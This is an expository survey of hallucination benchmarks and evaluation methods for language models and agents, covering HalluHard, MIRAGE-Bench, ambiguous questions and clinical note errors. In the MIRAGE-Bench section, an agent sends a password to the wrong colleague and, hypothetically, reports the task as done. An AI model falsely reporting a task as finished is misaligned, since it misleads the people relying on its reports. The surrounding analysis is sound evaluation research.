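A model can err by contradicting an earlier turn, but also by agreeing with its own earlier answers when they were wrong. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in three-turn conversations in fields where errors have serious consequences. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, called seed questions.

| Field | Seed questions | Where they come from |
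|---|---|---|
| Law | 250 | An existing set of legal questions, plus 50 that a model wrote in the style of past bar exams |
| Research | 250 | Abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them rarely cited and half cited over 1,000 times |
| Medicine | 250 | Clinical guidelines available before 2023 |
| Coding | 200 | Requests for help in Python, Scala, R and Elixir |

A second language model plays the user. After each of the first two answers, it reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question. Every question in the first three fields comes with an instruction to cite a source in the text for each factual claim.

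Fan and colleagues largely share HalluLens's definition of hallucination, but they use the model's citations instead of Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data. If a cited source exists and contains the claim, they take this as evidence that the model drew on that source.

The judge extracts the claims that have citations and takes up to five from each response. For each claim, it searches the web in up to five rounds and opens the most promising pages and PDF files. It then selects the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words in all, and checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either answer is no. The judge doesn't check statements without citations, so it misses any false ones.

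A citation to a real source that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch than a citation to a nonexistent source, which a reader can expose just by looking for it. In one example, a model cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and writes that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper actually requires answers that do not change over time, but a reader who only checked that it exists would miss the error.

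For research questions, Fan and colleagues publish separate rates for failed references and unsupported claims. They instruct their judge to count a claim as unsupported whenever its source fails the check for being real, which inflates the rate for unsupported claims. Subtracting the failed references from the unsupported total leaves the claims whose source is real but does not support them.

| Model | Source does not exist as cited | Source exists but does not support the claim | Total |
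|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Web search removed most of the bad references for both models. It halved the unsupported claims for Claude but barely changed the figure for GPT-5.2. With web search, nearly every GPT-5.2 citation led to a real paper, but the paper did not fully support the claim in about 49% of those cases, down from about 66% without search.

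The difference between the two models may come partly from the sources they choose. Fan and colleagues observe that Claude cites encyclopedias much more often, while GPT more often cites research papers, many of which are PDF files that the models could not open from the search results. A model can more easily support a claim from an encyclopedia page that it has read in full. But a researcher may want the original paper, and the benchmark gives no credit for choosing the better source.

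### How strict the citation check is

Under the judge's rules, partial support counts as no support. In one case, a model attributed advice on teaching physics to a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck. The judge found that the book encourages students to learn from struggle, but rejected the claim because the sample questions for students were not in the book. The human annotators accepted the claim as a fair application of the book's ideas.

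The judge treats references the same way. It rejected one because the model gave an article's pages as 637–644 when the publisher lists 637–645. Under the researchers' definition, a model that states a finding correctly but gets the last page wrong has not hallucinated the finding. The rates are best read as the share of cited claims that fail a strict citation check, which is probably higher than the share that are false.

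In a test on more than 120 claims from ten research answers, the judge matched the annotators' consensus in 97.0% of decisions about whether a source existed and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. An older method that reads only search engine snippets matched the consensus in 81.8% of decisions about support. In half of the cases where the new judge was right and the older method was wrong, the deciding evidence was missing from the snippets.

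For coding, the judge checks for packages that don't exist, installation commands that can't work, and invented functions or arguments. It checks the whole response at once because a function that isn't in any library online may be defined earlier in the response. The same seems to apply to functions the model defined in earlier turns, so a judge that reads only the latest response could wrongly call them invented.

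### Rates by field, web access and turn

The table gives the rates for selected models, averaged over the three turns. To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the seed questions in each of the first three fields and all 200 in coding.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
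| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |

Web search helped a great deal in research and medicine. It made no difference for GPT-5.2 in law, and Claude did slightly worse with it in coding. In the coding column, one invented function makes a whole response count as a hallucination, while in the others, each claim is counted separately. The headline figure of about 30% for Claude with web search is an average over both kinds of count.

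All these models date from 2025. Without extended thinking, GPT-5 averaged 71.8% over the four fields and its successor GPT-5.2 58.8%, so the models of late 2026 probably do better still.

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, and often saw the same wrong citation reappear. For research questions, they counted how many wrong references from the first answer appeared again later.

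| Model | Wrong references in the first answers | Repeated later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

A small number of wrong references reappeared, but most did not, so literal repetition can explain only part of the rise. However, a model can also build on an error without citing it again.

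In coding, the rates fell over the conversation. The researchers attribute this to the conversations starting with a broad request and narrowing to fixing one function, which leaves less room for invention. Narrowing might also explain the rise in the other fields. The simulated user in the legal conversations is told to ask specific questions about precedents, and a specific question about a case or a paper calls for details that appear in few places besides the source.

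A side experiment with 350 short questions fits this explanation. Models tended to decline questions about artworks and papers that did not exist, but often gave wrong answers about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to guess about an obscure paper because its training data contained traces of it. If follow-up questions move toward obscure details, hallucination rates would rise even for a model unaffected by its earlier answers.

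A model may get the third question in a conversation wrong because the question is hard or because its first two answers contained errors. Correcting those errors and asking the third question again would show which. If the model then answers correctly, the earlier errors probably caused the mistake; if not, the question was hard. The conversations in HalluHard always include the model's full, uncorrected history, so the benchmark's hallucination rates by turn cannot distinguish the two explanations.

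### What an agent's actions are checked against

An agent's context also includes its surroundings, such as a web page, a file system or a log of completed steps, which change as it works. The agent's errors may appear only in its actions, as in Liu and colleagues' example of the missing "Submit" button. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an action hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the information the agent has, and divides that information into three parts.

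| What the action is unfaithful to | Examples |
|---|---|
| The task instructions | Using commands that the agent made up; acting on wishes the user never stated |
| The interaction history | Repeating a finished step; ignoring an earlier result |
| The observed environment | Clicking a nonexistent button; misreading a list of files |

One case takes place in a simulated company, where the agent has to send two colleagues, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson, separate messages about their passwords.

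| Step | What the agent does | What the page shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends Mike his message | The chat with Mike | Correct |
| 2 | Tries to open the chat with Mark in one badly formed command, instead of clicking a button and then typing his name | Still the chat with Mike | Wrong action |
| 3 | Writes Mark's message and sends it | Still the chat with Mike | Hallucinated action |

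The second step is an error but not a hallucination, because the agent didn't know how to operate the page. In the third step, the agent assumes that the second one worked, although the page shows otherwise, and sends Mark's password to Mike. Sending it to the wrong person also breaks the instructions, so the categories overlap. Zhang and colleagues treat the case as a failure to take in the page, which is sensible because reading the page would have prevented the leak.

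The reference here is what the agent could see, which may differ from the actual state of the page. For example, a website might remove a button just after the agent last looked, and the agent might then click where it was. If the reference is the page's actual state, as it could be under Liu and colleagues' definition, the click falsely implies that the button is still there and counts as a hallucination. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the click fails but is not a hallucination, because it is faithful to what the agent observed. Zhang and colleagues also don't count an error as a hallucination if it happens because the relevant history no longer fits into the text the model can read.

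The benchmark's definition is also stricter because it counts an answer as a hallucination if the agent had no basis for it. In a second case, an agent asks a colleague, Huang Jie, for a list of people who attended a meeting. Huang Jie asks which department organized it, which the agent has no information about. DeepSeek's chat model answered that it was the Engineering department, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user. Nothing in the agent's context contradicts DeepSeek's answer, so it would be labeled "unknown" if that context were the reference, but the benchmark counts it as a hallucination.

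### Frozen decisions

Agents are hard to test because small differences early in a task lead to different situations later. Zhang and colleagues ran agents on tasks from existing benchmarks and looked for moments when a hallucination was likely. They saved everything the agent could see at those moments, including the instructions, history and current page, so that every tested model has to choose the next action from the same situation. They kept only moments in which the available information was enough to make the right decision, and used a model to write variations on some of them.

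A model judge reads the agent's written reasoning along with its action and labels the response as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. An incomplete response might keep searching for a field that doesn't exist without inventing it or reporting that it is missing. The table shows the share of hallucinated responses for two of the tested models.

| Situation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
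| Someone asks the agent for information it does not have | 37.1% | 32.3% |
| The page does not change as expected | 20.5% | 38.5% |
| The goal cannot be reached | 45.7% | 59.3% |
| The instructions are unclear or misleading | 20.3% | 34.8% |
| The history contains repeated actions that achieved nothing | 32.5% | 34.5% |
| The history contains an action that the system reported as an error | 18.5% | 31.1% |
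| A pop-up appears | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| All situations | 29.0% | 33.9% |

Agents had the most trouble with goals they couldn't reach. For example, when a user asks an agent to fill in a field that the form doesn't have, the agent often acts as if the field were there. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training for chat causes this, because it rewards plausible answers when information is missing.

These models are old, and the researchers chose the moments because they were risky, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. The judge agreed with human labels in only about 76% of 160 cases, so small differences between models mean little. A frozen moment also ends after one action, so it shows whether an agent makes a particular mistake but not what the mistake leads to.

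### When one error leads to many

After sending Mark's message to Mike, the agent might report that both colleagues have been informed and mark the task finished. An evaluator who counts every false claim or action would then count several hallucinations, all from one misreading of the page. Counting only the first error seems fairer, but it would leave this run with no hallucinations even though a password leaked. The first error was the badly formed command, which was not a hallucination.

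It makes more sense to ask at each step whether the model had enough information to detect that something had gone wrong. When the agent wrote Mark's message, the page showed the chat with Mike, so the leak is a new error and not just a consequence of the earlier one. If a software bug had displayed Mark's name above Mike's chat, the agent could not have detected the problem, and the error would lie with the software.

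The frozen moments in MIRAGE-Bench meet this condition by design, since each contains enough information for a correct decision. The tested model also didn't produce the history it receives. This is also true of HalluWorld's terminal tasks, in which models answer questions about another model's recorded session. When such a history contains an error, the tested model didn't make it but can fail to recover from it. GPT-4o's 31.1% on histories with a reported error measures this failure to recover.

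Evaluators have a harder time telling what information a chatbot had available when it answers from memory. If it says that Google was founded in 2001, for example, nothing in the conversation contradicts that date. The evaluator can ask for the date again in fresh conversations, several times because answers vary. If the model usually says 1998, it had learned the right date, and its earlier answer caused the later errors. If it usually says 2001, it would probably have made those errors anyway. Ahmed and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to isolate the effect of outdated documents.

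The same test works when the user supplied the false date. If a model can produce the right date but still calculates with the wrong one, it has deferred to the user, as some models in *KC-Bench* did over the expired phone number. Better factual knowledge would not prevent this error.

How much a repeated error should count depends on who will use the count. A lawyer who receives an invented case in three successive answers has one citation to remove but three chances to copy it into a filing. A developer who wants to know how often the model invents cases should count it once. HalluHard counts each repetition that its judge samples. An evaluator who links every repeated or derived error to the original can use the same labels to calculate the count with and without these later errors.

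| Later error | Where it started | What the model had to go on | How to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google turns 25 in 2026 | The model's own wrong date | Only its memory | Derived from its own error |
| Google turns 25 in 2026 | The user's wrong date | Only its memory | Derived from an uncorrected user error |
| An invented case, cited again | The model's first answer | Its memory, or a web search if it had one | Repeated error |
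| Mark's message goes to Mike | A badly formed command | A page showing the chat with Mike | New error |

The third column is often a matter of degree. The page with Mike's chat was directly in front of the agent. But in a task of several hundred steps, the only sign of an early mistake may be one line in a log that the agent read hours earlier. Two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the agent should have noticed it.

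## The user's question, purpose and moment in time

A label can also depend on information that only the user has. Suppose that at the end of 2024 someone asked a chatbot when the Giants last went to the playoffs, and it answered 2021. That is true of the San Francisco baseball team but false of the New York football team, which last played in the playoffs in January 2023. An evaluator who knows both teams' records still can't label the answer without knowing which team the user meant.

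Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, use the question about the Giants as an example of underspecification, which is when a question has several possible interpretations and nothing in it shows which is right.

| What is missing | Question | Answer | True if the user means | False if the user means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two names | When were the Giants last in the playoffs? | 2021 | The baseball team | The football team |
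| The country | How old must people be to buy alcohol? | 18 | The UK | The US |
| The date | Above what sum must a British party declare a donation? | £7,500 | Early 2023 | 2024 |
| The measure | How big can this plant become? | Two metres | Its height | Its diameter |

Such gaps are common in test questions. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle had a small model classify 3,824 questions from four popular benchmarks. It marked 16% of the questions in one benchmark and 53% in another as underspecified. These shares are rough, because the model matched only 77% of the labels on 150 questions that an expert had reviewed. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) audited two sets of questions about pictures and found that 59% of one set and 47% of the other were ambiguous. The plant question comes from this audit. If the answer key gives the height, a model that correctly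 gives the diameter is marked wrong.

### Asking, assuming or guessing

A model that receives an incomplete question can ask what the user means, state an assumption before answering, or guess. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond, using 142 factual questions and a copy of each with the main subject removed. A question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

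Five openly available models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases where the question was incomplete, and answered in the rest. The share of attempted answers that were wrong rose from 39.1% with the full questions to 52.0% with the incomplete ones. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions named an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

The 52.0% is hard to interpret as a hallucination rate because it mostly measures how often models failed to guess a subject the researchers had hidden. The answer key was still the one for the full question, so a model that thought of Sitting Bull and answered "Sioux" would be marked wrong, although nothing in the question contradicts it, while a model that answered "Apache" would get credit for a lucky guess. Under Liu and colleagues' unified definition, both answers should probably count as unknown until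 someone specifies the chief.

Some of the human labels were also wrong at first. The two raters agreed on 92.5% of the correctness labels they both assigned, but both had counted requests for clarification as wrong answers, against the study's rules. Sadi and colleagues changed 247 labels, 238 of them on incomplete questions. Without these changes, the error rate on incomplete questions would have been about two thirds, by a rough calculation from the published counts.

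*TIPS* (2026) uses no answer key. Its model judge accepts a request for clarification or an abstention, and rejects any direct answer that ignores the missing information, even if that answer is what the user wanted. This rule is sensible for the example of the unnamed chief, but it seems too strict when one reading is far more likely than the others, as when someone asks how far away the moon is without naming a planet.

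An unstated country is easier to overlook, because the answer seems complete. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. They ran each prompt in English and Mandarin under three sets of instructions, producing 2,520 responses. When the instructions required a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5% of responses to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of responses to Mandarin prompts. Many people write in English about the rules of Canada or Germany, so the language of a prompt is a poor guide to which country the user is asking about.

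An annotator labelled each response with the country whose rules it assumed, or as covering several countries, general, or a refusal. Wang and Suresh did not check whether the rules were correct, but their label would be useful in a test that did. A correct account of American unemployment insurance that names the United States contains no false claim, even if the user lives in Germany. But if the response tells the user "you can claim for up to 26 weeks", it makes a claim about the user, which is false for most German workers.

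There is some evidence that vague questions do not lead to more hallucination. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied research agents, which search the web in many steps and write a report with citations. They first compared the initial and final versions of queries that three junior researchers had typed into one. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final version contained new information, most often about scope, such as a period or a place. They then removed this kind of information from benchmark queries and scored the resulting reports against the original, complete queries.

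The reports met the original need much less well, but the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them barely changed. With everything removed, it rose by 0.5 percentage points for one agent and fell by 2.1 for the other, and neither change was statistically significant. Wen and colleagues conclude that underspecification does not increase hallucination, which is fair if hallucination is measured against the cited documents. But a citation check cannot detect that a report is about the wrong country, because a page on American law does support a claim about American law.

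### Contextualized Evaluations

An evaluator who doesn't know what the user wanted can invent the missing context. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) does this systematically by adding invented follow-up questions and answers to the query. For the query "Is coffee good for you?", an evaluator might also see the question "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes".

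The researchers sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets that developers use to compare models. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) labeled whether each query needed more context, and all three labeled 1,881 queries as needing it. The same models wrote follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. The researchers picked one model's list at random for each query and kept only the questions that all three models rated as important, about nine per query. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each question so that together the answers described a consistent, invented user.

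Three human annotators checked each of 154 sampled queries. The majority judged about 76% of the follow-up questions important, and about 90% of the answer sets realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete.

The researchers then compared pairs of models in three set-ups. In the first, neither the models nor the evaluators saw the context. In the second, only the evaluators saw it, and in the third, both did. Each evaluator picked the better of two responses or called a tie. The table shows how often the majority preferred each model in one of the three pairs.

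| Who sees the context | Model judges: GPT-4o | Model judges: Gemini 1.5 Flash | People: GPT-4o | People: Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 39.1% | 53.0% | 40.2% | 48.8% |
| Evaluators only | 53.7% | 46.0% | 40.9% | 50.5% |
| Models and evaluators | 68.1% | 31.8% | 52.8% | 33.0% |

The ranking reverses for both model judges and people, but for different reasons. When only the evaluators saw the context, the responses were still written for the bare query. The model judges changed their preference anyway, while people's preferences hardly changed. People preferred GPT-4o only once the models also had the context and wrote new responses. The comparison between Gemma-2-27B and Jamba-1.5-Large shows the same difference between model judges and people. So for human evaluators, the reversals seem to come mainly from how well each model adapts to a user.

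Context also raised agreement between evaluators by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points. The gains were significant for model judges, but only one of the six was significant for people. Malaviya and colleagues measure agreement as the average share of evaluators who side with the majority. Three people choosing at random among the first response, the second and a tie would score about 63%, so the 66% to 71% that people reached without context was not far above chance.

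These findings concern preferences. Nobody checked the responses for false statements, so neither the gains in agreement nor the reversals are evidence about hallucination.

About 18% of the sampled queries lacked essential information, as in "What is the best team in the league?", and 2% were ambiguous. For these queries, whether a claim is true can depend on the missing context. But 76% were open-ended (a query could belong to several types), and for those the context often affects only how useful an answer is. For example, a biologist and a ten-year-old who ask how antibiotics work would prefer different explanations, and both explanations can be true.

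The coffee question falls in between, because "coffee contains antioxidants" is true whoever is asking, while "coffee is good for you" may be false for someone with high blood pressure. To adapt the method to hallucination, researchers would keep the response fixed, label each claim once without the context and once with it, and report which labels changed. Sadi and colleagues' similar-looking experiment does nearly the opposite, since it changes what the model sees and keeps the answer key fixed.

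### When the evaluator invents the user

An invented user can bias a comparison between models. Malaviya and colleagues excluded the two competing models from judging each other, but not from creating the context. GPT-4o helped to write and check the follow-up questions and chose all the answers, so its responses may suit the user better because it partly invented that user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also wrote questions, went from a near tie with Llama-3.1-405B to winning 75.3% of the model judges' comparisons when all the models had the context. Alternatively, GPT-4o and Claude may be better at following instructions. Having a model outside the comparison write the context would help to distinguish these explanations.

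The invented details can also favour a particular kind of user. When Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how well GPT-4o's default responses suited different audiences, the responses seemed to best suit people from Western cultures and with middle to high incomes, though these ratings agreed only weakly to moderately with human ones. A context writer with the same leanings would invent users whom the default answers already suit, so the test would not show that the answers suit other users less well.

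Model judges differ in how they react to extra text. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), an explanation of the user's request consistently helped judges on one safety dataset but made no significant difference on another. Irrelevant text did not affect most of them. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) describes judges that changed their rating of the same answer when it appeared beside other models' answers, some in opposite directions.

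An evaluator can also excuse a real error by choosing a convenient context. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle had models rewrite underspecified questions to make them complete, and the answers then mostly shared more words with the expected answers. GPT-4o's score on this measure rose from 34.6% to 51.8% on one benchmark. But the rewriting model had seen the expected answers. The researchers call the result an upper bound and show that the new questions share few words with the answers, but a rewritten question can still give clues in other words. For example, mentioning the club's owners can make "Manchester City" much easier to guess.

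The expected answer to the question in the paper's title is Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City. The Championship is English football's second division, and Manchester City has long played in the division above, so the answer key looks worse than the model's reply. Rewriting the question to fit the key would hide this problem.

In another case the classifier seems too lenient. The question asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The composer is Franz Liszt and the expected answer is Almroth Wright, who worked on typhoid. Gemini 2.5 Flash named Edward Jenner, who is famous for the smallpox vaccine. The classifier marked the question as underspecified because the cause of death is contested. But the question is clear even if historians disagree about the answer, and "Jenner" looks like an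 ordinary mistake.

It would be fairer to write down the plausible readings of a question before seeing any response, and then label the response under each reading. If the chatbot had said in 2024 that the Giants last reached the playoffs in 2019, it would have been wrong about both teams, so the answer would be labeled false on either reading. The answer "2021" would be labeled true on one reading, and a separate label could record that the chatbot didn't say which team it meant.

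### Answers that expire

Most questions don't give a date because people assume it is today. In a benchmark, the assumed date is often the day someone wrote the answer key. Bang and colleagues object to using TruthfulQA, a popular test of common misconceptions, as a hallucination benchmark, partly because many of its questions are time-sensitive.

An outdated answer can look like an invention to someone who checks only the current facts. In 2024 the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* described a chatbot that gave the thresholds for declaring political donations as typically £7,500 for parties and £1,500 for candidates. The £1,500 figure was right, but the £7,500 figure was out of date because the threshold for parties had risen to £11,180 in November 2023. An evaluator who records the date of the question and the period for which the evidence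 holds can label the £7,500 figure "false in 2024, true until November 2023", and a developer would then know to look for old data.

The same record helps when annotators disagree. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, lists the causes of 38 disagreements among 159 pairs of labels. Outdated data explained four of them, and an ambiguous question contributed to 15.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Timeliness covers whether an answer is current and whether it allows for the possibility that the chatbot's information is out of date.

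Many answers were reliable, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several also gave rules that apply in one of the UK's four nations as if they applied in all of them, much like the country defaults that Wang and Suresh found. Full Fact also found a few clear inconsistencies. Testing on a single day would either miss these or make a bad day look typical. A minor difficulty with repeated testing is that the answer key has to change on the same day as the law. With 22 questions, the benchmark is better for identifying kinds of error than for estimating how common they are.

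Even tests with many more questions tend to combine different kinds of error. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises an analysis of 151,872 answers from AI platforms before the US midterms. As the title suggests, the headline finding groups inaccurate and outdated answers, although a chatbot that repeats last year's deadline needs a different fix from one that invents a deadline.

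Users sometimes ask for an answer as of a past date. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent earlier periods, and for some questions its judge compares answers for "factual accuracy (in the specified historical context)". If a user asks how many planets a 1950 textbook would list, the right answer is nine, even though the accepted count is now eight.

### False premises and requested fiction

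A claim-by-claim check can miss a false premise in the user's question. Suppose a user asks why Google's founders waited until 2001 to start the company, and the chatbot replies that the dot-com crash had made office space cheap. The crash did make offices cheaper, so the one explicit claim can pass, even though the answer falsely implies that Google began in 2001. To catch this, an evaluator has to add the answer's implied claims to the list, so whoever extracts the claims must read the question too.

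A user who asks for fiction wants invented content, so the evaluator checks the text only against the user's premise, as in the comic scene about Holmes. If the user asked for a historical novel with accurate dates, the evaluator would also check the dates, but nothing else, against the historical record.

Some requests are hard to assign to either group. A participant in the *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* study asked for the scientific career of "the famous fictional chemist Dr. Alistair Finch" from a novel, with three quotations from peer-reviewed articles criticising his work. The study classes this as a trick prompt, for which the ideal response is to point out the false premise, but the prompt calls Finch fictional. Someone writing a satire about academia would want the quotations invented, while a student who believed the articles existed would be badly misled by them. If the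 user's purpose is unclear, a model could write the quotations and state clearly that they are made up, which would serve the satirist and warn the student.

### What the reader believes

The student and the satirist illustrate the main argument for the scale. Müller, Steiger and colleagues, who developed it, object that hallucination categories "classify the text" and leave out the reader. A cautiously worded error that a user notices and ignores gets the same label as a confident one that the user acts on.

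Their scale is a questionnaire that people fill in after using a chatbot. It covers factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation and whether the chatbot responds to correction. Each of the five has one favourable and one unfavourable statement, which people rate from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The score is:

(favourable rating − unfavourable rating) ÷ 4

Someone who agrees that the response was factually reliable (+1) and strongly disagrees that the chatbot often made things up (−2) gives an accuracy score of 0.75. The overall score is the average of the five scores and runs from −1 to +1.

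In the test, 193 people each used two of five chatbots in late 2025, for 15 minutes apiece, which gave 386 evaluations. They wrote their own prompts, including at least three on subjects they knew or could easily check and at least three trick prompts like the one about Finch. The average score was 0.24 overall, 0.34 for accuracy, 0.18 for sources and 0.09 for presentation. People agreed in 43.8% of the evaluations that the chatbot had presented false information in a confident and misleading way, but in only 22.8% that false information was frequent.

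The ten ratings were consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this, was 0.87). That is a good sign for a questionnaire, but it doesn't show that the scores correspond to real errors. The trick prompts probably also lowered the scores, so the scores don't describe ordinary use.

A person who noticed nothing false has no good way to rate one statement about presentation, "False or fabricated information was easy to recognize." This may partly explain why presentation had the smallest share of consistent paired ratings (61.0%), though the researchers think the reason is that people find confident errors hard to judge.

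The bigger difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that people can't report errors they don't notice. A user who believes all of a chatbot's false statements will give it high marks. An answer's appearance may also mislead people. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators tended to value dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible.

The scale therefore can't replace labels on the text, and so far nobody has compared the two. Müller and colleagues propose a study of at least 200 conversations in which users complete the questionnaire and experts check the facts. They say the scale should be renamed or restructured if the correlation between the two is below 0.20. Such a study could identify conversations in which users trusted false answers. It would record only what users believed at the end of a session, so researchers would have to ask them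 again later to learn whether they had acted on a false answer.

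## The professional field and the harm an error can do

A chatbot that gets the year of Google's founding wrong will seldom hurt anyone, but a clinical note that changes a patient's daily aspirin from 81 mg to 325 mg could cause bleeding. Both errors count the same in a hallucination rate because each is one false claim. They differ in severity, which is how much harm an error could do to the person who relies on it. Severity depends heavily on the field of work, and researchers in medicine, journalism and law have developed their own categories for the errors that worry them most.

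### Medical categories and the individual patient

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define a medical hallucination as any misleading medical content that a model generates. They list twelve types in five groups: factual errors, outdated references, spurious correlations, fabricated sources or guidelines, and incomplete reasoning.

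The types overlap because they are defined by different criteria. "Diagnostic" refers to a clinical task, "memory-based" to a cause, and "input-conflicting" to a relation with the supplied text. In one example, a model recommends amoxicillin, a form of penicillin, for a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy. The researchers class this as input-conflicting, but it fits equally well under "decision-making", their type for inappropriate treatment.

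*CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctors what happened in hospital. The system compares every sentence with that patient's record and looks for seven types of error.

| Error type | Record | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Pneumonia | Tuberculosis |
| Medication | Aspirin 81 mg | Aspirin 325 mg |
| Test result | Blood glucose 96 mg/dL | Blood glucose 196 mg/dL |
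| Numerical value | Blood pressure 120/80 | Blood pressure 180/120 |
| Negation | No history of diabetes | History of diabetes |
| Time | Admitted yesterday | Admitted last week |
| Invented fact | No mention of an appendectomy | An appendectomy |

A sentence can have more than one type of error, which makes sense because a false "history of diabetes" gets both a negation and a diagnosis wrong.

The system also grades the evidence for each sentence as E1 (explicit support in the record), E2 (indirect support), E3 (no support) or E4 (contradiction). A diagnosis of diabetes inferred only from long-term metformin gets E2. This grade seems more useful to a doctor than the flat rejection that *AgenticSum* requires, because it shows that the diagnosis is probably right but has only indirect support.

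The grades measure how strong the evidence in the record is against a sentence, not how severe the error is, although Ye and colleagues treat E4 as the most dangerous grade. An invented operation, which could mislead a surgeon, gets a lower grade (E3) than a wrong admission date (E4), which is often harmless.

On 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, the trained detector found 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of the contradictions it flagged were real. A model had inserted errors into the test material, and naturally occurring errors may be harder to find.

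Checking a statement against the patient's record matters because it can be true of most patients but false of one, such as the claim that coffee is good for you when the patient has high blood pressure. An evaluator with only a textbook would accept "You can safely take amoxicillin" even if the patient is allergic to it.

To judge medical advice, an evaluator needs a reference that combines the patient's record with medical knowledge, because a summary can be faithful to the record and still report a dangerous treatment. For example, if a hospital prescribed amoxicillin to a patient who is allergic to it, a summary that reports the prescription is faithful.

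Guidelines also have conditions that a patient may not meet. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for checking medical responses, gives the example of a response that recommends a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and cites a US guideline. The patient's LDL cholesterol is 195 mg/dL, and the guideline excludes patients above 190. A statin may still be the right drug, but the response wrongly implies that this guideline covers this patient.

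The same model judges responses separately for safety, compliance and ethics. A chatbot that correctly diagnoses a patient may still exceed the role that the law allows it. The checker must also label a response "unsafe" whenever missing information leaves a serious concern open. If nobody has recorded whether a patient has allergies, the claim that amoxicillin is safe for her is unknown under Liu and colleagues' unified definition, but the checker would label the advice unsafe. That caution suits a tool meant to stop bad advice, but treating its "unsafe" count as a hallucination rate would overestimate how many responses were false.

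### What a clinical note leaves out

A clinical note can be dangerous even if every sentence in it is true. If a patient tells the doctor about a penicillin allergy and the note leaves it out, the next doctor may prescribe amoxicillin. Under most definitions this omission is not a hallucination, because the note contains no false claim.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted both kinds of error. In 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, they used language models, mostly GPT-4, to generate 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

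| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of the errors) | 286 (16.7% of the errors) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The two percentages in the second row have different denominators, so it is misleading to say that omissions were a little over twice as common when there were nine times as many.

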